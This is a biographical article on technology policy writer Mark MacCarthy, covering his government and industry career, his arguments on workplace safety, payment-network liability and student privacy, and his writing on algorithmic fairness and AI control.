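# Mark MacCarthy: his career in government, industry, Georgetown and Brookings, and his writing on AI policy

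## Education and government service, 1978 to 1988

Mark MacCarthy is an American writer and teacher on technology policy. He has a doctorate in philosophy, teaches at Georgetown University in Washington, D.C., and publishes through the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. He spent most of his career in government and business, working as an economist at a federal safety regulator and as an aide to a congressional committee, and later representing the broadcaster ABC, the card network Visa and a software industry group. His book *Regulating Digital Industries* came out in 2023. According to his Brookings profile, his commentary now covers AI regulation, privacy, competition and content moderation.

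The dates below come from the curriculum vitae that Brookings hosts, and the undated post from the profile.

| Years | Post | Organisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1978–1981 | Economist | Occupational Safety and Health Administration, U.S. Department of Labor |
| 1981–1988 | Professional staff member | Committee on Energy and Commerce, U.S. House of Representatives |
| 1988–1994 | Vice president for government affairs | Capital Cities/ABC |
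| 1994–2000 | Principal and senior director | Wexler-Walker Group, a policy consultancy |
| 1999–present | Adjunct professor | Georgetown University |
| 2000–2008 | Senior vice president for public policy | Visa |
| 2011–2019 | Senior vice president for public policy | Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA) |
| 2019–present | Nonresident senior fellow | Institute for Technology Law and Policy, Georgetown Law |
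| 2019–present | Senior fellow and advisory board member | Future of Privacy Forum |
| Current | Nonresident senior fellow | Center for Technology Innovation, Brookings |

Some of these titles are specific to Washington. Congressional committees employ policy specialists, called professional staff members, to prepare hearings, bills and reports. These staff do much of the drafting but do not vote. Someone in a government affairs or public policy post represents a company or an industry before legislators and regulators. SIIA is a trade association, which its member companies fund to speak for their industry. An adjunct professor teaches particular courses without belonging to the permanent faculty, often alongside another job, as MacCarthy did throughout his time at Visa and SIIA. A nonresident senior fellow writes under a think tank's name while working mainly elsewhere.

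### Education

MacCarthy earned a B.A. from Fordham University in New York, a Ph.D. in philosophy from Indiana University in 1975 and an M.A. in economics from the University of Notre Dame in 1978. He went to work for the safety regulator the same year.

### The workplace safety agency

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which Congress created through a 1970 law, sets and enforces rules on workplace hazards, from unguarded machines to toxic dust. MacCarthy's curriculum vitae describes his job there as "conducting economic analyses of safety and health regulations" but doesn't name specific rules.

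The purpose of such an analysis depended on the agency's procedure, which MacCarthy described after leaving, in *A Review of Some Normative and Conceptual Issues in Occupational Safety and Health* (1982). Under Eula Bingham, who ran OSHA from 1977 to 1981, the agency first asked whether a substance damaged health. If it did, the agency looked for an exposure level that would cause no damage. For anything that caused cancer, it assumed that level was zero unless someone proved otherwise. If zero was unattainable, it chose the lowest level that available technology could achieve. It then asked whether the industry could afford to comply, but never whether the lives saved were worth the money. A rule could count as feasible even if it drove some firms out of business, as long as it did not cripple the industry as a whole.

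Employers challenged this procedure in court, and two of the cases reached the Supreme Court while MacCarthy was at OSHA. The first concerned benzene, an industrial chemical. OSHA had cut the permitted concentration in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. In July 1980 the Court struck down the new limit by five votes to four. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the record held no direct evidence that 1 part per million posed a risk or that lowering the limit would make workers safer. The agency had relied instead on its general policy on carcinogens. After the ruling, OSHA had to show that current exposures posed a significant risk before it could regulate.

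Justice John Paul Stevens gave only the two ends of a range for what counts as a significant risk, writing that one chance in a billion plainly was not significant and one in a thousand was. Only a plurality of the justices joined his reasoning, according to Open Casebook's *OSHA Standards to Regulate Risks*. The Court also left open whether OSHA had to weigh costs against benefits, which was the question industry most wanted answered.

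That question arose again over the standard for cotton dust, which causes byssinosis, a disabling lung disease of textile workers. The mills opposed the standard, and so did some people in government. Resources' *Worker Safety and Health at the Crossroads*, written while the benzene case was pending, recounts how White House officials charged with fighting inflation had argued that cheap respirators would work as well as expensive engineering controls. In June 1981 the Court upheld the standard. It held that Congress had already struck the balance when it told OSHA to protect workers "to the extent feasible", and that the agency could not strike a different one in individual rules. The evidence was also much stronger than in the benzene case. The Environmental Law Reporter (1981) pointed out that the cotton dust rule was based on a well-documented hazard and did not rely on the cancer policy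 that had led the Court to reject the benzene limit.

The two rulings were more consistent than their outcomes suggest. MacCarthy concluded that they left OSHA's method almost intact, except that the agency now had to show a significant risk, on health grounds alone, before regulating down to the lowest feasible level. The second ruling carried extra weight because President Reagan had ordered agencies in February 1981 to issue major rules only where the benefits to society outweighed the costs. OSHA's new head, Thorne Auchter, had planned to review the cotton dust and lead standards on that basis, but he dropped the cost-benefit step after the decision.

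### The argument against pricing safety

MacCarthy wrote the article with support from the Center for Philosophy and Public Policy at the University of Maryland, and by the time it appeared he had moved to the House committee. It is a philosophical paper about an economist's technique, and much of it depends on an opening distinction between a risk to one person and a toll on a population, which differ even when the same numbers describe both. His example was coffee, which researchers at the time suspected of causing pancreatic cancer. If they were right, drinking it raised the yearly chance of the disease for a person in their early fifties from 7 in 100,000 to somewhere between 14 and 21, an increase many people would not worry about. Across the United States, however, coffee drinking would cause about 12,000 cancers a year. Whether a person should stop drinking coffee is a private question,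 and answering it does not settle the public question of whether a country should accept 12,000 cancers a year. MacCarthy thought that the word "risk" made people more likely to consider the private question.

He also argued that danger at work differs from the dangers people choose. People who hang glide enjoy the test of skill and smokers enjoy cigarettes, but workers don't enjoy breathing asbestos. Most people have to work, and they often lack the information or bargaining power to insist on a safer job.

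MacCarthy looked for moral grounds for safety rules, which economists usually justified as a way to correct a faulty labour market. He found several, but thought none of them complete. One was that workers may have a right to a minimum of protection. Such a right does not determine how much protection is enough, however, and he doubted that it could entitle anyone to demand huge spending to remove a risk too small to notice. Another ground was fairness. If the government taxed firms for each unit of toxic exposure, firms that could clean up cheaply would do so and the rest would pay the tax, so a worker's safety would depend on the employer's costs. The last ground was what he called public values, people's convictions about what kind of society they want, as distinct from what they want for themselves. He imagined a lottery in which people accept a chance of death for cash. Even if every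 player acted rationally and violated nobody's rights, the public could still decide that the lottery showed too little respect for life.

MacCarthy then turned to cost-benefit analysis, which requires putting a price on a life saved. One method counted the future earnings of the people who would otherwise die. MacCarthy rejected it, as most economists by then did, because it values the poor less than the rich and gives no value to old people without an income. Economists preferred to use wages. If dangerous jobs pay more than safe ones, the difference shows how much extra pay workers will accept for the risk. For example, if workers accept an extra $500 a year for an added one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a rule that removes that risk for 10,000 workers would save ten lives a year, and the analyst would value the benefit at 10,000 times $500, or $5 million.

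MacCarthy had technical objections to using wages to value safety. Some studies found that dangerous work paid more, some found that it paid less, and others found no link. His main objection concerned the market for risky work. If that market functions properly, he argued, workers are already fully compensated for the risk and there is no case for a safety rule. If it functions badly, its wages don't show what safety is worth, and analysts shouldn't use them to judge a rule meant to correct that market.

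The dilemma is clever, but he overstates its second half. The defects he lists (workers' ignorance, weakness and immobility) would all tend to hold danger pay down. A price drawn from such a market could therefore still serve as a minimum, and a rule that passed the test at that price would also pass at the true one. He anticipated the alternative of taking the price from what people pay for seat belts or smoke detectors, and replied that behaviour at home need not reveal anything about the value of safety at work.

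A further objection applies however well the market works. Wages show how people trade pay against their own safety given the jobs on offer, but a regulator needs to know what people think of changing those jobs. Some citizens who will never set foot in a mill want mills to be safer because they think it right. An analyst can ask how much they would pay for that, but the answer measures how strongly they feel, not the merit of their ideal, which is a matter for public argument.

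MacCarthy criticised the alternatives almost as strongly. A cap on spending per life saved, say $3 million, would make programmes consistent, but regulators would have to treat a dreaded disease forced on a few workers the same as a hazard that many had accepted freely. Supporters of a cap replied that every safety decision already implies a price per life, so it was better to state it openly. MacCarthy answered that they had confused a consequence of a decision with the reason for it. One can always divide the cost of a rule by the lives it saves, but that figure may have played no part in the choice. He thought rules that guard against the worst case suited catastrophes and poorly understood chemicals, but could become ruinously expensive over time if applied everywhere.

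MacCarthy was uneasy even with OSHA's own method, which the Supreme Court had just upheld. Nobody had said how much a rule could hurt an industry and still count as feasible. A factory might be able to afford controls on each of several chemicals but not on all of them at once, so someone would have to choose among them. He suspected that officials would go on weighing costs against benefits and describe the result as feasibility. He wanted them to weigh efficiency openly against rights, fairness and public values, without converting everything to money. He admitted that this approach gave them no rule for deciding when to stop, and wrote that "much further work needs to be done."

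He returned to the two cases in "Closure in Occupational Safety and Health", a chapter in Engelhardt and Caplan's *Scientific Controversies* (1987), a collection on how disputes over the use of scientific knowledge end, or reach "closure". Workplace safety was one of its four main examples, along with nuclear power, the supposed cancer drug Laetrile and the classification of homosexuality as a disease. The volume's general claim is that such disputes depend on ethical, economic and political interests as well as facts. MacCarthy's earlier article shows that he thought the dispute over workplace safety was only partly settled. The Court had decided who must prove what, and had ruled out cost-benefit tests for limits on toxic substances. It had not decided whether such tests could govern rules on machinery and other safety hazards, or help the agency choose which chemical to regulate first.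 It had also left open the coffee problem of whether a "significant" risk meant a high chance of harm to each worker or a large number of deaths overall.

### The Dingell committee

In 1981 MacCarthy joined the staff of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, where he covered telecommunications, broadcasting and cable for its chairman, John Dingell, a Democrat from Michigan. The largest issue in that field was the break-up of AT&T, which then ran most of the country's local and long-distance telephone service. The Justice Department had sued the company in 1974. In an account included in a Congressional Research Service information pack (1984), Bruce Owen, a former economist at the department, wrote that officials had to choose between confronting the monopoly and leaving it alone to slow the technology down. AT&T had pressed Congress for a law that would have all but outlawed its new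 long-distance rivals. In January 1982 the company settled by agreeing to give up its local networks. Later that month, subcommittees of the Energy and Commerce and Judiciary committees held two days of joint hearings, published as *Proposed Antitrust Settlement of U.S. v. AT&T* (1982).

The settlement left a dispute over who would pay for local telephone lines. Long-distance rates had helped to pay for them, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephones and broadcasting, now wanted to move part of that cost onto a flat monthly charge for every subscriber. Dingell fought the charge on households. In 1984 he, MacCarthy and Timothy Nulty published "... Or a Free Ride for AT&T?" in the economics magazine *Challenge*. The title places the three of them among the company's critics, and "free ride" may reflect the view that long-distance carriers were about to use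 the local network at householders' expense. Because it carries the chairman's name, the article is evidence of Dingell's position at least as much as of MacCarthy's.

It is also the only item from these years in his list of publications that deals with communications. Committee staff seldom sign their work, and the members get the public credit for the rest. The other major dispute of 1984 was over a bill to set national rules for cable television, which divided cable operators, cities and telephone companies. In June the trade magazine *Broadcasting* (1984) reported that Dingell had offered a compromise between the cable and telephone companies, and Congress passed the Cable Communications Policy Act that October. In 1987 President Reagan vetoed a bill, with Dingell among its backers, that would have written the fairness doctrine into law. The doctrine had obliged stations to air opposing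 views on controversial issues, and the FCC abandoned it after the veto. The following year MacCarthy went to work for Capital Cities/ABC, one of the broadcasters under the committee's jurisdiction.

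## Representing companies in Washington, 1988 to 2019

### ABC and the Wexler Group

Capital Cities/ABC owned a television network, local stations, cable channels and newspapers. Its stations needed licences from the FCC, and Congress could change the terms of those licences. MacCarthy represented the company before both, according to his Brookings curriculum vitae. There is little public record of what he argued there. The best guide to his thinking is a history he wrote just after he left the company, which covers a dispute to which ABC had been a party.

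He was at the Wexler Group by March 1995, when he presented *Broadcast Self-Regulation* (1994) at a Columbia University symposium. A law journal published the paper the same year. It is about the codes of conduct that broadcasters wrote for themselves through their trade association, the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), and why most of the codes failed.

In 1926 the federal government lost its power to assign radio frequencies, and stations began to drown each other out. The NAB asked all 536 stations to promise to keep to their old wavelengths and hours. Only 150 agreed, while five new stations opened every week. MacCarthy thought the industry could easily have drawn up a workable plan, but some stations would have had to close for the good of the rest, and none would do that voluntarily. The chaos lasted until Congress created a regulator in 1927.

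Later codes, which covered programmes and advertising, had mixed results. A 1939 rule against selling airtime for controversial opinions drove the radio preacher Father Coughlin off the air in about a year. But the NAB did not restrict cigarette advertisements in the 1960s, when they brought in a tenth of broadcasters' advertising revenue, and Congress eventually banned them from television. The NAB did limit advertising in children's programmes to nine and a half minutes an hour, and in 1974 the FCC cited that limit as a reason not to impose its own.

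Two court cases then ended enforceable codes. Congress pressed the FCC, whose chairman pressed the networks, and in 1975 the NAB told stations to keep entertainment unsuitable for families off the air between 7 and 9 p.m. Television writers sued. A federal judge ruled in 1976 that the chairman had coerced the industry and that broadcasters had no right to hand programming decisions to a trade association. An appeals court overturned the ruling in 1979, but that year the Justice Department sued the NAB over its limits on advertising, which it said kept the price of airtime high. The NAB settled in 1982 and soon dropped the whole code.

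When Congress took up television violence again around 1990, the industry therefore wrote standards that had no collective enforcement. MacCarthy was at ABC when it issued joint standards with NBC and CBS in December 1992. The networks added warnings to parents in 1993, and in February 1994 they agreed to an annual public assessment of the violence they broadcast. Senator Paul Simon, their chief critic in Congress, then promised to oppose legislation for the time being.

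MacCarthy admitted that competition could wear down standards that nobody enforced. His remedy was for officials to publicly criticise companies that broke the industry's own standards, without regulating them or threatening to. The history he recounts only partly supports this idea. In 1976 a coalition of parents, doctors and campaigners started naming the companies that advertised on violent shows, and warned of a boycott. The networks introduced no new action series in the 1977–78 season, but action shows came back once the coalition had moved on. The concessions of 1993 and 1994 are even weaker evidence, because the networks made them while Congress was considering several bills on violence.

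The truce didn't last long. In September 1995 Senator Kent Conrad told the Senate about a magazine article on the new television season. By his summary, the family viewing hour was dead (Conrad, 1995, *Prime Time Television*). The following year Congress required new television sets to include the V-chip, which lets parents block violent programmes. Manufacturers had adopted a voluntary standard for the device in 1994.

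At the Wexler Group, MacCarthy advised companies in children's television, cable, telecommunications, electronic commerce and financial services. His curriculum vitae lists no clients, and private advice of this kind leaves little public record. His next employer's business was electronic commerce and financial services.

### Visa and the payment blockade

Visa's network connects the banks that issue its cards with the banks that serve shops. When MacCarthy joined the company in 2000, shopping was moving online, and legislators were starting to see payment cards as a way to control websites they could not otherwise reach. In much of his recorded work for Visa, he explained to legislators what a card network could and couldn't do.

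A 1998 law, the Child Online Protection Act, penalised websites that let children see material harmful to minors, but gave them a defence if they had asked visitors for a payment card. In his first appearance, *Testimony of Mark MacCarthy* (2000), he told a commission set up under the law that having a card did not prove a user was an adult. Many parents made their children authorised users of their credit cards, and some children under 17 had their own debit cards. He also warned that a child who used a parent's card without asking might set off a criminal investigation, and he asked the commission to look for better ways of checking age. He was right about the cards, but his argument also suited Visa, which had little to gain from having its cards used to check ages on pornography sites.

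Pressure over internet gambling was harder to deflect. At a July 2001 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Financial Services' *Financial Aspects of Internet Gaming* (2001), the chairwoman cited an estimate of 1,200 to 1,400 gambling websites, up from fewer than 25 in the mid-1990s. The most serious offenders operated offshore. According to Card Player's *Court Rules Internet Gambling Is Not Illegal*, a federal judge had dismissed test cases against Visa and MasterCard that February, partly because he read the main federal gambling law as covering only sports betting. But one committee member said at the hearing that he would introduce a bill to stop people betting online with credit cards.

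MacCarthy testified that the networks already had a way to block such bets. He later described it in *What Payment Intermediaries Are Doing About Online Liability and Why It Matters* (2010), an article for a Berkeley law journal. It works as follows:

1. A customer enters a card number on a gambling site, and the site sends a request for approval to its own bank.
2. The request includes a four-digit code for the merchant's line of business (7995 for gambling) and a marker showing that the sale is online.
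3. Visa's network passes the request to the bank that issued the card.
4. If online gambling is illegal in that bank's country, the bank declines every request that carries both the code and the marker. A bank in a country that allows online gambling can approve them.

The General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, noted in *Internet Gambling* (2002) that banks could decide for themselves whether to block gambling payments. A casino could get around the system by registering under a false code, such as the one for a T-shirt shop. Visa's staff therefore placed bets on popular sites and traced each payment through the network. If the code was wrong, they told the casino's bank to correct it and later tested the site again. This work was done by hand and could never stop, because merchants would otherwise have gone back to the false codes. The codes also show only a merchant's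 type of business, so banks that used them blocked legal bets along with illegal ones.

No code could identify sales of child sexual abuse images or of drugs without a prescription. From 2002 Visa paid an outside firm to search the web for sites that displayed its logo and seemed to sell abuse images, and it later extended the searches to drugs. The firm tried to buy from each site it found. If the payment went through, Visa told the site's bank to cut the site off, and fined the bank if it took more than seven days. MacCarthy described these programmes to Congress in 2005 and 2006, including at two hearings before the committee he had once worked for. In August 2006 the firm was checking more than eleven million sites a day and found two that took Visa. That is good evidence that the sellers had lost access to Visa, but not that they had stopped selling. A witness from a missing children's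 charity told Congress that they seemed to be moving to other payment methods.

Visa acted on complaints about tobacco and pirated music but did not search for either itself. In January 2005 the attorneys general of 42 states wrote to the card networks that almost all online tobacco sellers were breaking the law. Within two months the networks verbally agreed to stop handling illegal sales.

The music complaints were more difficult, as MacCarthy told a House subcommittee in 2007. Visa's rule was to refuse sales that were illegal in either the buyer's country or the seller's. In 2005 the record industry complained about Allofmp3.com, a Russian site selling cheap downloads. Visa took outside legal advice and concluded that the site was illegal in Russia and in the countries where most of its customers lived. The site's Russian bank stopped handling its Visa payments in September 2006, and soon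 afterwards did the same to a sister site. The sister site's owner sued the bank and won, because no Russian court had found the site's sales illegal. Visa then let the bank handle payments from Russian customers only.

### When should payment companies be liable?

MacCarthy left Visa in 2008 and was teaching at Georgetown when he wrote the Berkeley article. It addresses intermediary liability, a company's legal responsibility for wrongs that others commit through its service. Law professors Ronald Mann and Seth Belzley had argued in 2005 that liability should fall on whoever could stop the wrongdoing most cheaply, whether or not they were to blame, which made payment companies an obvious candidate.

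MacCarthy thought cheapness was the wrong test. He first asked whether the victim and the company could reach a deal without a new law. The jeweller Tiffany, for example, had sued eBay for not doing more to keep fakes off its site. Tiffany could have offered to pay for extra checks, and the two companies had talked for years. Because they never agreed, MacCarthy inferred that the checks would have cost more than they were worth to Tiffany. The inference is shaky because a company has little reason to pay for something it hopes a court will give it for free, a possibility MacCarthy acknowledged in a footnote.

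Next he weighed costs and benefits. The party that can enforce a law most cheaply may still spend more than the harm it prevents would cost. He also wanted to count easily overlooked costs, such as blocked legal sales, lawsuits abroad and imitation by other governments. France, which bans the sale of Nazi memorabilia, could copy the American approach by ordering French banks to block payments for it. Card networks have no code for such goods, so they would have to search the web for sellers. A network might cope with one such demand but not with one from every country.

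His last consideration was fairness, which depended on how directly the company was involved, what it knew and intended, and how serious the harm was. In his work on factory safety, he had also refused to judge by efficiency alone. He now viewed cost-benefit analysis more favorably, but he mostly applied it to commercial losses, such as those from piracy, which are easier to price than lives.

By these standards he found almost no case for new duties on payment companies. He thought they were too passive to blame for gambling, and that voluntary blocking could have spread without the law Congress passed in 2006. That law required them to have reasonable procedures for stopping unlawful bets, and the regulations accepted the existing codes as one way to comply. But neither specified which bets were unlawful. One federal statute appeared to allow online betting on horse races, but the Justice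 Department said it was illegal, and a bank had to choose which to follow. MacCarthy preferred a bill from Representative Barney Frank under which the government would license gambling sites and protect companies that handled their payments.

MacCarthy thought child abuse images and illegal drugs did such grave harm that payment companies had a duty to look for sellers. He saw no need to compel them, because they were already doing so. On copyright, he agreed with a 2007 appeals court ruling that Visa was not liable for payments to websites selling stolen photographs. Judge Alex Kozinski had dissented, arguing that the card companies profited from piracy and could simply expel the pirates. MacCarthy replied that expelling them was not so simple, and cited the Russian case.

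The argument is weakest in calling these deals "voluntary". Mann and Belzley had observed that companies made them because they expected legislation if they refused. MacCarthy answered that if the pressure had worked, there was no need to legislate. Yet he had reported in his broadcasting paper the conventional wisdom that broadcasters seriously restrain themselves only when they believe the government will otherwise act. If the same is true of card networks, the threat of a law helped produce their good behaviour, which might end if the threat did.

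Civil liberties groups had the opposite worry, that informal deals let officials suppress things without passing a law or going to court. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that the tobacco agreement stops Americans from buying products that are legal to buy online. It also argues that deals over serious crimes lead to deals that protect drug makers and copyright owners. The legal scholar Annemarie Bridy made a related argument against payment blockades, and a review in Jotwell places her argument in a literature on "proxy censorship".

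MacCarthy shared some of this concern. He wrote that the companies' discretion left room for "private, strategic, and unaccountable decisions", and he wanted governments to agree on common rules before asking anyone to enforce them. He doubted that an American law could do much to protect payment companies from lawsuits abroad. Douglas (2017), in *PayPal is New Money*, was more hopeful about legislation and proposed a safe harbour from copyright claims for payment companies, like the one that already covers internet providers.

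It is hard to judge how independent the article was of Visa. MacCarthy signed it as a Georgetown adjunct, disclosed his former job at Visa, and noted that some passages came directly from his testimony. Visa would have welcomed its main conclusion, that new liability for payment companies was unnecessary. But he also left companies less room to refuse to act, by arguing that they must obey local law even when their users would prefer other rules, and that they sometimes have to act against serious harm when no law requires it.

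He later published two articles on payment security. "Information Security Policy in the U.S. Retail Payments Industry" came out in 2011, and an article on how government and private companies each keep financial data secure followed in 2012. The Berkeley article had touched on the subject. When thieves steal card numbers from a shop, the banks that issued the cards bear much of the expense. The card industry's standard forbids shops to keep security codes after a sale, and Minnesota had given that rule legal force by making shops that broke it repay the banks after a breach. MacCarthy cited this as an example of liability for other people's wrongs, since the shop pays for what the thief did.

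### The software association and the Student Privacy Pledge

From 2011 MacCarthy ran SIIA's policy work and advised its members on privacy, AI ethics, content moderation and competition. The members sold software and digital information, some of it to schools, and laws on the use of personal data affected them directly. Most of his advice was private, but he also published articles under his own name on privacy and the fairness of algorithms, both issues that affected these companies.

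His best-known project there was the Student Privacy Pledge, which SIIA and the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, launched in 2014. Parents and state legislators were objecting to schools giving students' records to online services. Companies that signed promised to collect and use students' personal information only for authorised educational purposes, and not to sell it or use it to target advertising at them. More than 350 companies had joined by the time he left SIIA. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Welcomes Mark MacCarthy as Senior Fellow* describes him as a key partner in developing the pledge.

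Unlike the later broadcasting codes, the pledge had an outside enforcer. Signing was optional, but a company that breaks a public promise to consumers may be guilty of deception, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can take action against it. The industry did not have to police its own members, the practice that had got the NAB into trouble. But the FTC could hold a company only to what the pledge said.

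In December 2015 the Electronic Frontier Foundation complained to the FTC that Google, which had signed the pledge, was collecting the browsing histories of pupils who used its Chromebook laptops through a syncing feature that was on by default. It also objected that Google tracked pupils when they left its classroom tools for its general services, such as YouTube. Google said that it was keeping its promises. Both sponsors of the pledge rejected the complaint, and the Future of Privacy Forum said that syncing simply let pupils find their settings on whichever machine they used. The foundation later argued that the pledge's definitions were too narrow because they left out services built for the general public that schools also used. This gap mattered because a pupil might use both kinds of service in one lesson under the same account.

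The year the pledge began, MacCarthy published "Student Privacy: Harm and Context" in an information ethics journal. He retired from SIIA in 2019 and has since been blunter about the limits of corporate good intentions. In an interview in Ray (2026), *GTA Spotlight*, he said that technology companies exist to make a profit and that serving the public is the government's job. To give companies that job, he said, is "to misplace their function in the system".

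## Georgetown, Brookings and the turn to AI policy

### The 2026 interview

In a July 2026 interview with Ray for a Georgetown alumni network, MacCarthy introduced himself as a teacher before listing his other jobs. Besides Georgetown, he had taught at Indiana University, Notre Dame and the University of Maryland. He spent most of the interview on AI but didn't explain what first drew him to it.

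Students should understand, he said, that today's AI "is just mathematics". An employee of the chip maker Nvidia had told him that everything the company produces comes down to multiplying matrices, or grids of numbers. MacCarthy likes this description because it discourages speculation about machine consciousness, which he thinks takes up too much of the debate on technology policy. He finds the subject interesting, and the last part of his own course on AI ethics covers it. But he wants policymakers to treat AI systems as tools that people have to keep under control.

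MacCarthy called human control of AI the biggest ethical challenge of the near future. The machines are complex and people give them complicated tasks, so control is hard even if the machines have no desires of their own. His main example was war. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, doesn't want its technology used in autonomous weapons, but he said armed forces already use it to select targets by combining more information than any person could absorb. He doubted that putting a human at the end of that process gives meaningful control, especially when the person has many decisions to make. He saw the same problem in medicine if machines take over decisions from doctors.

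He is nonetheless an enthusiastic user of AI. He recommended using Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini constantly, but warned that their answers are sometimes misleading or wrong.

### Teaching and fellowships

According to Georgetown University, MacCarthy's main appointment is in the graduate school's Communication, Culture & Technology programme, where he teaches technology policy. He also teaches privacy and AI ethics in the philosophy department. His ProMarket biography mentions courses on content moderation and the ethics of speech, and he has also taught competition policy for technology companies.

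His Brookings curriculum vitae lists only his teaching for 2008 to 2011, the years between Visa and SIIA, but he also wrote the Berkeley article on payment companies and "New Directions in Privacy: Disclosure, Unfairness and Externalities," which was published in 2011. An externality is an effect that a deal has on people who took no part in it. He later used the idea to explain why machine learning threatens privacy.

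In 2019 he became a nonresident senior fellow at Georgetown Law's Institute for Technology Law and Policy, where he writes on privacy, competition, algorithmic fairness and AI. He has also held a fellowship at Georgetown's business school, and in the 2026 interview he mentioned a connection with the university's Center for Privacy and Technology.

### Fairness in algorithms

MacCarthy began publishing on AI while he was at SIIA. In November 2017 the association issued a set of ethical principles for AI and data analytics. In the announcement (SIIA, 2017), he cited benefits of the technology such as helping doctors diagnose patients and lenders find creditworthy customers. He also said companies would earn trust only if they reviewed their projects for ethical problems and publicly explained how they did it.

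He presented the principles, grouped under rights, justice, welfare and virtue, at a privacy conference in spring 2018 that Above the Law covered. He told the audience that regulating AI in general "would be like regulating regression analysis", a standard statistical method. Particular uses might still need rules, he said, and a lender couldn't escape the fair lending laws by saying that it used AI.

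His most philosophical work on the subject is *Standards of Fairness for Disparate Impact Assessment of Big Data Algorithms*. His curriculum vitae dates it to 2017, and he posted it online in April 2018. A rule or algorithm has a disparate impact if it affects a protected group worse than others, even if no one intended it. An organisation testing for disparate impact has to choose a statistical standard, and two of the most popular standards conflict.

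Suppose a lender uses an algorithm to reject applicants who seem likely to default. One group of applicants defaults more often than another, perhaps because past discrimination left its members with less wealth.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Applicants who would default | 40 | 100 |
| Applicants the algorithm rejects | 40 | 100 |
| Rejected applicants who would have defaulted | 32 | 80 |
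| Rejected applicants who would have repaid | 8 | 20 |

The lender approves 80% of group A and 50% of group B, which is a large disparate impact. Whether the algorithm is unfair depends on the standard:

- **Predictive parity** requires its predictions to be equally reliable for both groups. It passes, because 80% of the people it rejects in each group would have defaulted.
- **Equal error rates** require it to make mistakes equally often for both groups. It fails, because it wrongly rejects 5% of the people in group A who would have repaid (8 of 160) and 20% of those in group B (20 of 100).

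Better programming can't remove the conflict unless it makes the predictions perfect. Let *d* be the share of a group that would default, *v* the share of rejections that are correct, and *c* the share of defaulters whom the algorithm catches. Then:

wrongful rejection rate = *d*/(1 − *d*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *c*

In the example, *v* and *c* are 80% for both groups, so only the first term differs. It is 0.25 for group A and 1 for group B, so the wrongful rejection rate is four times as high in group B. The lender could lower that rate to 5% by relaxing its cut-off for group B. If it then rejected 50 people who would have defaulted and 5 who would have repaid, about 91% of its rejections in group B would be correct, compared with 80% in group A, so its decisions would no longer satisfy predictive parity. It would also have made 30 more loans that end in default.

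The best-known real case is COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether an offender will reoffend. MacCarthy discussed it in an essay that the Michael Dukakis Institute's *The Ethical Character of Algorithms* summarises. Critics objected that the score wrongly labelled African Americans as high risk twice as often as whites. Its defenders replied that its predictions were correct about 60% of the time for both groups. Both claims could be true, and MacCarthy concluded that an algorithm "inevitably has an ethical character".

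In the longer article, he connected the two standards to an old disagreement about the purpose of anti-discrimination law. Some people think the law should stop arbitrary treatment of individuals. They want only accurate predictions, so predictive parity is enough for them. Others think the law should improve the position of disadvantaged groups, and they will give up some accuracy for equal error rates or equal approval rates.

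MacCarthy saw a disagreement about merit behind this, which he explored through the American philosophers Robert Nozick and John Rawls. Nozick held that people are entitled to what they gain from their talents. Rawls thought that nobody deserves the talents they are born with, so society may arrange rewards to help those who have least. MacCarthy argued for an exception to the merit principle that would allow organisations to use group standards, and he examined how far Supreme Court decisions would let them. This position is notable for someone then working for the software industry, since it gives companies a reason to accept less accurate products. The case for the exception is weaker in lending than in hiring, because a borrower who defaults is also worse off.

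The same April, he published the chapter *In Defense of Big Data Analytics* (2018) in a Cambridge handbook on consumer privacy. The editors put it in the part on the value of tracking technologies, before the part on ethical and legal objections.

### From SIIA to Brookings

After leaving SIIA in 2019, MacCarthy became a senior fellow at the Future of Privacy Forum, his partner in the student privacy pledge. The forum said he would work on data ethics and AI, and it soon held a discussion with Brookings on whether a national privacy law should cover AI. MacCarthy wrote up his reflections for Brookings' technology blog, as he explained in *A Thoughtful Discussion of Privacy Issues Raised by AI and Machine Learning*.

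That Brookings post, *How to address new privacy issues raised by artificial intelligence*, appeared soon after President Trump's February 2019 executive order on AI. It is the earliest of his Brookings pieces on AI discussed here, but it doesn't establish when he became a fellow there. His published biographies give no start date for the fellowship, and his curriculum vitae doesn't list it. He was a fellow by November 2023.

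In the post, MacCarthy returned to externalities. When people disclose facts about themselves, they also help companies guess the same things about similar people. Machine learning makes these guesses much better, so companies may infer the religion or health of someone who has never mentioned either online. Giving people control over their own data can't prevent this, which MacCarthy saw as one more reason for a new privacy law.

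But he opposed special duties for AI, such as a general rule that systems must explain their decisions. He wanted regulators to set rules for each use, because the risk of relying on an unexplained pattern depends on the use. Staff at a Canadian hospital acted on a machine's finding that premature babies' vital signs become unusually stable a day before a dangerous fever, although nobody knew why. In another case, data showed that asthma patients survived pneumonia better than average, because doctors, knowing the danger, hospitalised them immediately. A hospital that relied on that correlation to decide whom to admit could have killed people.

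By the end of 2019 he had gone further, arguing in Brookings' *Fairness in algorithmic decision making* that developers should test their software for disparate impact before anyone uses it. Employers already had a rough test, the 80% rule, under which an algorithm that selects 10% of white applicants should select at least 8% of Black applicants. If it doesn't, the company should look for an alternative that works as well and does less harm.

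His best evidence came from software that hospitals used to decide which patients needed extra care. The software estimated need from past spending, but Black patients had received less care than equally sick white patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of those it recommended for help, and would have made up 46.5% without the bias. Routine tests would have exposed the problem, but hospitals were already using this and similar software for 200 million people by the time researchers found it.

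Correcting such a flaw makes a system fairer and more accurate. MacCarthy distinguished this from cases where the disparity reflects real inequality, as in the lending example above. In those cases, adjusting the results makes the system less accurate, requires a moral judgement and may break the law, because the company has to take race or sex into account. He was less careful about COMPAS, writing that it was twice as likely to make errors about Black people, though he had shown in his essay that this was true of only one kind of error.

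He didn't think companies would test enough voluntarily, because courts had become sceptical of disparate impact claims. He wanted Congress to consider requiring the tests, preferably by amending the laws on hiring, credit and housing so that the agencies already enforcing them would receive the results.

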